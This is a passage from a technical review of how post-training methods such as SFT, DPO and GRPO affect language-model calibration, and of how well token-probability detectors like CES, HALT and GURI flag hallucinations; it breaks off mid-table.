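Training only a LoRA adapter did less damage on all three tests, and extra epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001. This suggests that the damage depends on how far training moves a model from its pretrained state.

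The RLHF stage started from the model that had completed three epochs on Alpaca. Three epochs of PPO caused no significant further rise in ECE, and the researchers concluded that RLHF might not further harm an already instruction-tuned model.

This experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF than it seems. The PPO stage used LoRA, which had already limited the damage in the supervised stage, so the experiment compares full supervised tuning with a gentler form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model. The published settings omit the size of the KL penalty, so it is hard to judge how much PPO could have changed the model.

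*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that supervised training on general instruction data can significantly worsen calibration on a multilingual version of MMLU. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on tokens other than the target, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy. Targets that put all the probability on one response therefore seem to contribute to the miscalibration.

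Vicuna-7B may be another example. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.142 for this chat model on a mixture of three multiple-choice tests, where it was right 43% of the time. The paper describes the model as a product of RLHF, but its developers report only supervised training on conversations shared by users. Without a figure for its base model, Llama 2, it is unclear how much of the error came from tuning.

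Log loss favours calibration only on questions like the training data, and only until the model memorises that data. Instruction tuning can break both conditions. Suppose an instruction-tuning set contains one response to a prompt that people would answer in many ways. After several epochs, the model can reduce its loss by giving every token of that response a probability close to 1. If the sharper probabilities carry over to other questions, the model becomes overconfident on them, because its answers are no more accurate than before.

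### Three objectives on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three training objectives directly. They started three runs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba that had already been through post-training, and trained each for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven tasks. The objectives were:

- **SFT**, with the right answer as the target. For maths and trivia questions, the targets were correct answers that the model itself had written.
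- **GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **DPO**, with the SFT target as the preferred answer.

Four of the tasks ask for a label, such as "yes" or "no" or the topic of a news article. For these, the confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid labels add up to 1. For the other tasks, GSM8K and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a version of P(True).

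The first three columns of figures are averages over all seven tasks. The last two cover only the four label tasks, with mean confidence calculated from the paper's results for each bin.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, label tasks | Mean confidence, label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 88.7% | 88.2% |
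| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 87.5% | 99.4% |

SFT produced by far the best calibration. GRPO and DPO also had a lower ECE than the starting model, even though their mean confidence on the label tasks rose from 98.5% to 99.4%. Their ECE was lower because they made fewer mistakes, which is also how Xie and colleagues explain it.

On TriviaQA without documents, GRPO pushed the model's judgements of its own answers towards both extremes, making it underconfident about some answers and overconfident about others. In the bins containing the least confident 40% of answers, the trained model gave "Yes" a probability of almost zero, although between 14% and 30% of the answers in each bin were right. One bin in the middle of the confidence ranking had an average confidence of 0.96 but an accuracy of 67%.

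The ranking of answers changed much less than these probabilities suggest. AUROC barely changed after GRPO. Its small fall after DPO came almost entirely from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

Neither GRPO nor DPO used human preferences in this experiment. The rejected answer in each DPO pair was a randomly chosen wrong label for the label tasks and the "Yes" or "No" judgements, and an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA. A person comparing two chatbot responses faces a different choice, often between two plausible answers whose accuracy is hard to check. The DPO run therefore shows the effect of training on pairs that favour a correct label over a wrong one, or an answer over no answer.

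SFT also had an advantage over ordinary instruction tuning because it trained the model on correct answers from the same seven tasks later used to test it, and on correct "Yes" or "No" judgements of the model's own answers. Its log loss therefore acted directly on the probabilities that the researchers measured. The theory predicts good calibration under these conditions, and the result does not contradict the harm to calibration that Zhu and colleagues found after training on general instructions.

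Accuracy also depended on the source of the supervised targets. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

### Confidence during a chain of reasoning

Xie and colleagues measured confidence once per answer, but a model that reasons first produces probabilities throughout a long solution. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, examined how three kinds of training affect them. All the runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same collection of maths problems:

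- **SFT** trained on solutions from a larger model, keeping only those that reached the right answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** used GRPO, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was right.
- **On-policy distillation** had the model write its own solutions, then trained its probabilities for each token to match those of the larger model.

Li and colleagues do not report ECE, which cannot be computed from their confidence score. At each position, they take the $k$ most probable next tokens and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 give a score of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97. Since the score can exceed 1, it cannot be compared with accuracy, so the experiment tests ranking rather than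 calibration.

The table shows averages over four maths tests. AUROC measures whether confidence at the very start of the response is higher on problems the model goes on to solve. A problem counts as solved if the most common answer among many attempts is right. The last two columns compare a vote among all attempts with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
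|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was higher on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve, on all four tests. Three of the tests have only a few dozen problems each, but the fourth, MATH500, has 500, and the AUROC there was 0.255. A detector that flagged low initial confidence would mostly flag problems the model could solve.

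Once the model had written its solution, the same training gave the most useful confidence of the four. Keeping only the most confident tenth of attempts raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The same filter lowered the accuracy of the SFT and distilled models, but that does not prove that their confidence ranked solutions badly. A vote among a tenth of the attempts is noisier even if the tenth is chosen at random, and Li and colleagues did not include a random selection for comparison. The reinforcement learning model's gain is more impressive because its accuracy rose even though the filter removed nine votes in ten.

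To see where in a solution the signal appears, the researchers plotted average confidence over the course of right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. After reinforcement learning, the two curves were almost the same at first and separated once the model had committed to an approach. After SFT, right solutions had higher confidence for most of their length. After distillation, right solutions had higher confidence at the start, but wrong solutions had higher confidence by the end.

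The SFT model's steadier signal helped when the researchers used confidence to stop unpromising solutions early. With 30% of the usual token budget, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement learning model improved from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the budget, but only to 22.9% with 30%, perhaps because the filter acted before confidence had become informative.

Using confidence from the right part of each solution helps, though sometimes only slightly. For the distilled model, using only the first 60% raised the accuracy of the 10% vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the full vote's. Li and colleagues chose these intervals using AIME 2024, which is also one of the four tests.

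The correctness reward made confidence misleading at one point in the response and more useful at another, so a single score for the whole model would have hidden the effect. In theory, such a reward can destroy the ranking altogether, but it did not here.

### Repeated training on preference pairs

A standard preference dataset contains pairs of full responses, and training can pass over each pair several times. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the effect of this repetition by running DPO for ten epochs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They then asked the model 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities.

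| DPO epochs | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,630 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 0.324 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 2,045 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 2,409 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 2,137 |

The individual ECE values are not very informative because a geometric mean is not the probability of being right. The increase in ECE is more informative because the questions and the score stayed the same. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, which implies that mean confidence rose from about 76% to 84% between the first epoch and the tenth. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points over the same period. Higher confidence would then explain nearly two-thirds of the rise in ECE, and additional mistakes the rest.

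The first epoch seems to have changed very little. Huang and colleagues report 1,615 confident errors for what appears to be the starting model, but elsewhere give 1,366 and 1,630 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the change after one epoch is smaller than these discrepancies. They ran ten epochs as a stress test, so the table shows the effect DPO can have under heavy repetition rather than its usual effect.

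Repetition matters because the DPO loss on a single pair has no minimum. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the preferred response, multiplied by $\beta$. The loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so training can always reduce it by widening the margin. If the data included 100 people's judgements of the pair and 73 favoured the same response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1. With only one judgement per pair, the loss is the same as if all 100 people had favoured that response.

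Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" to describe a model favouring a response more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right. A DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62% on their mixture of tests. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the strength of the collapse to check whether ECE changed with it.

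The effect also differs between models. Starting from a supervised version of LLaMA-3.1, Huang and colleagues found that DPO raised the number of confident errors from 102 to 132. They say this comparison replicates on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements. In Qwen3-8B, however, the gap between the two largest logits did not grow uncontrollably. In one LLaMA lineage, they report that supervised training reduced the spread of probability over possible answers and preference training then widened the gap between the top two. This suggests that both stages contribute to overconfidence.

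### Concentration without a right answer

Some experiments measure how far post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, rather than the model's calibration. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. These questions have no right answer, so the models' confidence cannot be compared with their accuracy.

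Their main measure is the share of questions on which the favoured side gets the higher probability. If that side's probability rose from 0.51 to 0.99 on a question, the measure would stay the same, so it does not directly measure how concentrated the probabilities are. They also tested whether a model could still take the other side when told to.

In these experiments, models trained with SFT chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small part of the first epoch. Supervised training can therefore narrow answers drastically when every label favours the same side, because the other side never appears in the data. RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini also moved the models towards the favoured side. With both methods, a weaker KL penalty made it harder to get the model to take the opposing side.

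*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied OLMo-2, a family of models with published checkpoints for SFT and DPO. On a story-writing task, neither stage consistently narrowed the model's range of continuations more than the other. How much each stage narrowed it depended on the training recipe and the size of the model. A wide range of continuations is useful in fiction, and losing it does not imply that the model has become overconfident about facts.

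### Why the results differ

The starting model limits how much harm to calibration an experiment can detect. A calibrated base model can become much more overconfident, but a model whose confidence in its answers already averages 98.5% can hardly go higher. Zhu and colleagues began with a base model but applied RLHF only after instruction tuning had raised its ECE. The main runs by Xie, Li and Huang and their colleagues all began with models that companies had already tuned. These experiments can show whether more training reduces or worsens existing miscalibration, but not whether RLHF would have caused it in a calibrated base model.

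Much of the disagreement about SFT comes from differences in what the models were tested on. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on other material, while Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks. Supervised training can calibrate a model on the tasks it was trained on and harm its calibration on other material. However, general instruction tuning need not do much damage, since the Zephyr model in the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues remained well calibrated after SFT.

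The effect on calibration also depends on the reward. Rewarding correct answers on the tested tasks improves accuracy, which can lower ECE even as confidence rises. Rankings of chatbot responses contain little information about which MMLU option is right, so training on them may leave the option probabilities nearly unchanged or sharpen them without improving accuracy.

The KL penalty may also matter, but these experiments do not isolate its effect on calibration. Xie and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO. With a one-point reward for a right answer, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{1000}$, so the length of training, not the penalty, limited how much the model changed. Dierking and colleagues varied the penalty, but on questions where calibration has no meaning.

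None of these experiments trained a reward model on human judgements, used it for RLHF and measured ECE before and after that stage alone. The closest test using human judgements, by Huang and colleagues on HH-RLHF, used DPO. The DPO version of Zephyr was trained on preferences from GPT-4 rather than from people. The evidence that RLHF in the strict sense harms calibration therefore still comes mainly from comparisons of finished models, such as those by OpenAI and Anthropic.

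The evidence on correctness rewards is more direct, but it covers only models that had already been through post-training. GRPO left Qwen3-4B-Instruct badly overconfident on label tasks without much changing how it ranked answers, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it changed where in a maths solution confidence was informative. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to start from a calibrated base model, apply supervised training and human-preference RLHF separately and in sequence, and measure ECE and AUROC at several strengths of the KL penalty.

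## How well low probability flags wrong answers

Post-training often leaves a model overconfident, but low probability can still flag errors if wrong answers get lower probabilities than right ones. In tests on chat models, wrong answers usually do get lower probabilities, though often only slightly lower. On multiple-choice questions, the best models reach an AUROC of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On free-text answers, simple scores computed from token probabilities mostly have AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.75.

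### Multiple-choice questions

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether low probability still flags wrong answers when a model is poorly calibrated. They gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, using two prompt wordings, and collected almost 600,000 responses. They measured confidence as the probability of the option letter the model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 14 models.

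Low probability flagged wrong answers better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. For the ten most accurate models, AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt wording, compared with 20 of 40 for the other four.

To test how useful this ranking is in practice, the researchers let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost two points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two in three. A calibrated model could therefore answer whenever its probability was above 0.67. Because these models were overconfident, the researchers instead graded 20 randomly chosen questions and used the threshold that scored best on them. This worked almost as well as grading half of all the questions. The scores in the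 table are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score, answering everything | Score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

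SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are equally accurate and score almost the same when they answer every question. Abstaining when probability is low raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 25 points but SOLAR's by only 8, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Falcon 7B's large improvement is little evidence that its probabilities flag wrong answers, since any model can score zero by abstaining on every question.

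The kind of question also matters. AUROC averaged 0.72 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks which person or thing a sentence refers to. The models answered WinoGrande about as accurately as most of the other benchmarks, so low accuracy does not explain the difference. Plaut and colleagues suspect that its deliberately tricky sentences mislead models without lowering their confidence. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on WinoGrande.

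The chosen letter's logit, its score before the softmax turns it into a probability, ranked answers less well than the probability did for ten of the 12 models whose logits were available. Unlike a probability, a logit on its own doesn't show how close the competing options came.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. They did not test base models, so their results show that useful information remains after post-training but not how much post-training removed.

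### Simple scores on free text

A detector has to combine the many token probabilities in a free-text answer. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) tried the mean, lowest and highest token probability, with and without logarithms. For each of three recent open-weight models and three question sets, they kept whichever score worked best on a separate set of graded answers. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 and averaged 0.60.

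The lowest-token score works best when the least certain token is the one that decides the answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, provide evidence that it often isn't. They collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct and located the token where the answer itself began. The token with the highest entropy, where the model's probabilities were most spread out, was that token in only 20% of responses and was within one position of it in 32%. In the rest, the model was least certain about some other part of the sentence, which may have been only its phrasing. Around the start of the answer, the probability of the chosen token had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62.

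Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations. It ignores differences in wording but requires several answers to each question. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared it with scores that need less computation, using ten chat models and eight question sets. They generated 500 answers for each combination of model and question set and had GPT-4.1-nano judge them. The table shows AUROC for two of the models, averaged from the paper's results for the eight question sets.

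| Detector | Answers needed | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several | 0.648 | 0.588 |

Discrete semantic entropy estimates the probability of each meaning by counting the samples that express it, without using token probabilities. Kernel language entropy allows for degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into separate groups. SelfCheckGPT checks whether other sampled answers contradict the answer being tested.

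Average log-probability beat semantic entropy on all eight question sets for GPT-4o-mini and on five of eight for Llama. On TriviaQA with Llama, Villani and colleagues measured 0.73 for average log-probability and 0.70 for semantic entropy, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* had found semantic entropy ahead with a related Llama model. Whether semantic entropy does better therefore depends on details of the test, such as the prompts and the judge.

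Semantic entropy did particularly badly on the maths problems in GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Llama and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because the models wrote out their solutions. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and a judge that checks whether the full texts entail each other may put them in different groups.

Post-training may also weaken semantic entropy more than average log-probability, because a tuned model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

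### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Because an average can hide a single uncertain token, Villani and colleagues designed the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) to respond to both the average and the peak, using only one answer. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers that a judge has labeled free of hallucinations, and compute the entropy of the model's probabilities at every token.
2. Pool all these entropies into a reference distribution $\hat F_0$, where $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens with entropy of $z$ or less.
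3. For a new answer, compute the mean entropy $\bar h$ and the highest entropy $h_{\max}$, and look up both values in the reference distribution.
4. Combine the two shares with a geometric mean:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

Suppose a five-token answer has entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 1.50, 0.08 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.35 and their maximum is 1.50. If 82% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.35 or less and 97% have 1.50 or less, the score is √(0.82 × 0.97) = 0.89. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely. An answer with an entropy of 0.35 at every token would have the same mean but a score of 0.82.

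The entropies of right and wrong answers differ only slightly. For each of the 80 combinations of model and question set, Villani and colleagues pooled the tokens of each kind of answer and compared the two entropy distributions. In the median combination, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was ten percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 72 combinations. After they shifted the two distributions to have the same mean, the shapes differed significantly in all 80.

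This extra information adds little to detection. The average AUROC of CES was 0.665 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, in both cases about half a percentage point above average log-probability. The uncertainty on each AUROC was around three to five points. Over all 80 combinations, CES ranked near the top of 17 methods and did not differ significantly from semantic entropy or kernel language entropy. Its main advantage over those two methods is that it needs one answer instead of several.

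Villani and colleagues calculated the reference distribution and the AUROC from the same 500 answers, which could make the AUROC higher than it would be on new answers. This probably matters little, because a version whose reference distribution used all the answers and no labels did just as well. The reference distribution mainly rescales the entropies, so replacing it only slightly changes the order of the scores.

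The paper also proves that the test's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies of an answer are independent draws from one distribution, which the researchers accept is not strictly true. The guarantee is also weak at realistic lengths. If the threshold for the mean entropy lies a distance $\Delta$ above the mean for right answers, the bound on the false-alarm rate for an answer of $m$ tokens is

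$$\exp\left(-\frac{2m\Delta^2}{(\log d)^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a distance of 0.2 and an answer of 100 tokens, the bound is 94%, so it rules out almost nothing. Getting it down to 5% would take more than 5,000 tokens. Actual false-alarm rates can be far lower than the bound, but an operator would have to measure them.

Length also affects the score because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unusual token, so its highest entropy tends to be high even when nothing is wrong. Under the paper's independence assumption, the average value of $\hat F_0(h_{\max})$ for a right answer of $m$ tokens is about $m/(m+1)$, or 0.83 for five tokens and 0.98 for 50. A threshold chosen on short answers would therefore flag too many long ones. Villani and colleagues warn that the test loses power below ten tokens, and many factual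 answers are shorter than that.

### Log-probabilities as a time series

CES ignores token order. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) argue in *HALT* that order matters because uncertainty may rise and fall in a characteristic way around a false statement. Their detector, also called HALT, learns these patterns from labeled examples.

At each token, HALT takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives. It adds five quantities calculated from them:

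- the average of the 20 log-probabilities;
- the rank of the chosen token among the candidates;
- the entropy over all 20 candidates;
- the entropy over the alternatives alone;
- the change since the previous token in how evenly probability is divided between the chosen token and its strongest rival.

An answer of 50 tokens becomes a table of 50 rows and 25 columns. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network for sequences, processes the rows in both directions, so its output at each token depends on what comes before and after. HALT averages the outputs at the 15% of positions where they are largest and turns the result into a probability of hallucination. Averaging only these positions keeps a short burst of uncertainty from being diluted in a long answer. The detector has about five million parameters, compared with eight billion for the language model whose probabilities it uses.

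The researchers trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses to four kinds of task, including summarisation and question answering. They tested it on these tasks and six others, including mathematics and code generation. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for hallucinations and another for faithful answers. The F1 score for hallucinations combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, and the score for faithful answers is calculated the same way. A detector that flags everything therefore scores poorly, even if most answers are hallucinations.

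HALT scored 0.67 on the pooled test set with probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. A text classifier trained on the same examples without probabilities scored 0.62, so the token probabilities contain information that the wording does not. Token order also mattered. The best model that used only summary statistics for each answer scored 0.43, while every model that processed the tokens in sequence scored at least 0.55.

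Average log-probability had a macro-F1 of only 0.34, but this exaggerates its weakness. Shapiro and colleagues applied one threshold to ten very different tasks, and on some of them many of the simple scores gave almost every answer the same label. The gap between average log-probability and HALT is smaller in AUROC, which needs no threshold. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, average log-probability reached 0.63 and HALT 0.71. Even on macro-F1, HALT was not always better than a simple score. For code generation it scored 0.48, while the average entropy over the alternatives scored 0.67.

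For most of these results, the researchers obtained probabilities by running test responses from various models through Llama 3.1 8B, so the probabilities don't measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer. HALT detected text that was unusual in certain ways according to Llama's probabilities, whichever model wrote it. This is useful for checking text from an unknown source, but a company monitoring its own model needs results on that model's own answers.

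Shapiro and colleagues tested this separately on three question-answering and summarisation datasets. The table gives AUROC. They took the values for the other methods from another paper, so small differences may not be meaningful.

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

No method is best on all three sets, and the relative ranking of HALT and SelfCheckGPT reverses between CoQA and SQuAD, even though both contain questions about a passage. An operator can't infer from one benchmark which detector will work on another.

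HALT also needs separate training for each language model. When the researchers applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to those of Qwen 2.5 7B, macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 expected from random guessing. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor once the labeled responses exist. But a provider's update to its model can make the old detector unreliable even if users would notice no difference.

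### Which tokens hold the probability

False alarms often occur when a model can word the same claim in several ways. Suppose a model describing a building gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and "huge" 0.4. Either word is acceptable, so the low probability of "big" doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. If the alternative at 0.4 is "small", the low probability reflects uncertainty about the building's size. A detector that receives only the numbers 0.5 and 0.4 cannot distinguish the two cases.

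Goldshtein and colleagues use this example to argue that detectors should also receive the tokens themselves. Interfaces that expose the probabilities of the leading candidates normally expose their text too. Their detector, GURI, converts the text of each of the ten most likely candidates at each position into a fixed vector. A small network combines the vector with the candidate's probability, and a transformer processes the results for the whole answer to predict whether it is factual. The vectors are random, but the same text always gets the same vector, even when it comes from a different language model.

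GURI outperformed LOS-Net, an earlier detector with the same transformer design that receives only the probabilities. Across three open-weight models and three question sets, GURI's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for LOS-Net, and GURI scored higher in all nine combinations. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GURI averaged 0.72 and LOS-Net 0.67, although GURI scored slightly lower on TriviaQA. GURI performed equally well when it received the identities of the alternative tokens but not that of the chosen token, so the useful information is in the alternatives.

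It is less clear whether GURI has learned to tell synonyms from conflicting facts. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so they don't show that "huge" is closer in meaning to "big" than "small" is. The detector could learn this from thousands of labeled answers, but it could also learn that models often get dates wrong and flag answers whose candidates are numbers. Pretrained word vectors, which place synonyms close together, worked no better than random ones, though they should have helped if GURI relied mainly on similarity of meaning.

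The transfer tests are consistent with a mix of both explanations. GURI outperformed LOS-Net in 17 of 18 tests in which a detector trained on one language model's answers was tested on another's, usually by more than ten points. Each of these tests used the same question set for training and testing, so any patterns specific to those questions would carry over. When the researchers kept the language model fixed but trained the detector on HotpotQA and tested it on TriviaQA, or the reverse, GURI's average lead was only 3.8 points. Some of what GURI learns about tokens therefore seems to be specific to the question set.

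### Errors made with high confidence

Better use of the candidates can reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch an error when the model assigns almost all the probability to it. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies of a false answer then look just like those of a true one.

A model might be confidently wrong because it learned a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors with a different cause. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most probable answer and five using random sampling. They then asked the same questions after one of two short introductions. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some previously correct answers became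 wrong.

The researchers counted one of these errors as confident if its confidence was above the threshold that best separated the errors from an equal number of right answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and whether confidence was measured by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. A lower threshold would let through more errors, while a higher one would reject more right answers, many of which already had low confidence.

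Any imperfect detector misses some errors, so Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were random. They compared them under the two introductions and measured the overlap as the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for random groups of errors of the same size. Certain questions therefore tend to produce confident errors however the user asks them. This could mean that a distinct mechanism is at work, as the researchers suggest, or just that a model's confidence on a given question is fairly stable.

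Tuned models made more of these errors with very high confidence. In the child version, about 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The two models also received different prompt formats, so post-training may not explain the entire difference, but the Llama and Gemma models showed a similar pattern.

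The 10% to 40% range covers only errors on questions that a model can reliably answer, asked with introductions that the researchers chose because they provoke mistakes. Low probability may catch a larger share of errors on obscure questions, where the model has nothing reliable to recall. The experiment shows that these scores cannot detect some errors, but it doesn't measure how common those errors are in ordinary use.

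Yeom and colleagues measured how much probability models assign to the right answer when they make a mistake. At the position where the answer begins, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could start an accepted version of the right answer. If the total was at least 0.2 and the final answer was still wrong, they called it a commitment failure. In nine tuned Qwen and Llama models, these failures made up between 16% and 47% of all errors on short factual questions, and the share rose with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model made fewer mistakes than the one-billion-parameter version but had almost twice as many commitment failures, 780 compared with 401.

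These figures overstate how often the models had the right answer available. In about 80% of the cases, the model's first token matched the right answer and the error came later. When the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, although it may have reflected the probability of "Adam Levine" instead. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these possibilities. By a stricter count, between 3% and 10% of all errors were cases in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but chose a different first token.

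One cause of these stricter cases is that the right answer's probability is split between spellings. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, which together with rarer forms gave the right answer 0.50. But the most likely token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.31, so software that always picks the top token chose it. A detector based on token probability would probably flag this answer, because 0.31 is low.

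Larger instruction-tuned models assign the wrong token a higher probability. Its average probability in the stricter cases rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the 72-billion-parameter one, and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the Llama sizes. In the base models it stayed around 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, not size alone, makes models assign higher probability to wrong answers. Like other comparisons of released models, this one does not isolate the effect of RLHF or any other training stage.

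The comparison with base models could understate how much probability they put on a single answer. Given the same prompt, a base model often writes some filler before it answers, whereas a tuned model answers at once. The base model's first-token probabilities may therefore reflect how it starts a sentence rather than which answer it is most likely to give.

A detector could still catch some of these errors when the model commits more strongly to the wrong answer. In Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, the wrong token had an average probability of 0.44 in the stricter cases. Among right answers with a total of at least 0.2 on the correct meaning, the most likely correct token averaged 0.78, so low probability would still separate many wrong answers from right ones. The wrong token averaged 0.57 in the largest Qwen model, where an alarm that flags probabilities below 0.9 would still catch a typical error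 of this kind.

Yeom and colleagues report that when a wrong answer begins with the right token, large tuned models show almost no entropy at the second token. In the cases with the lowest entropy, however, the second token still fits the right answer. For example, a model that should name President George Washington may instead write "George Washington Carver", the name of an agricultural scientist. The model is right to be nearly certain of "Washington". The entropy relevant to detecting the error occurs just before "Carver", and the measurement at the second token does not include it.

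### Why most flags can be false alarms

How useful a flag is also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
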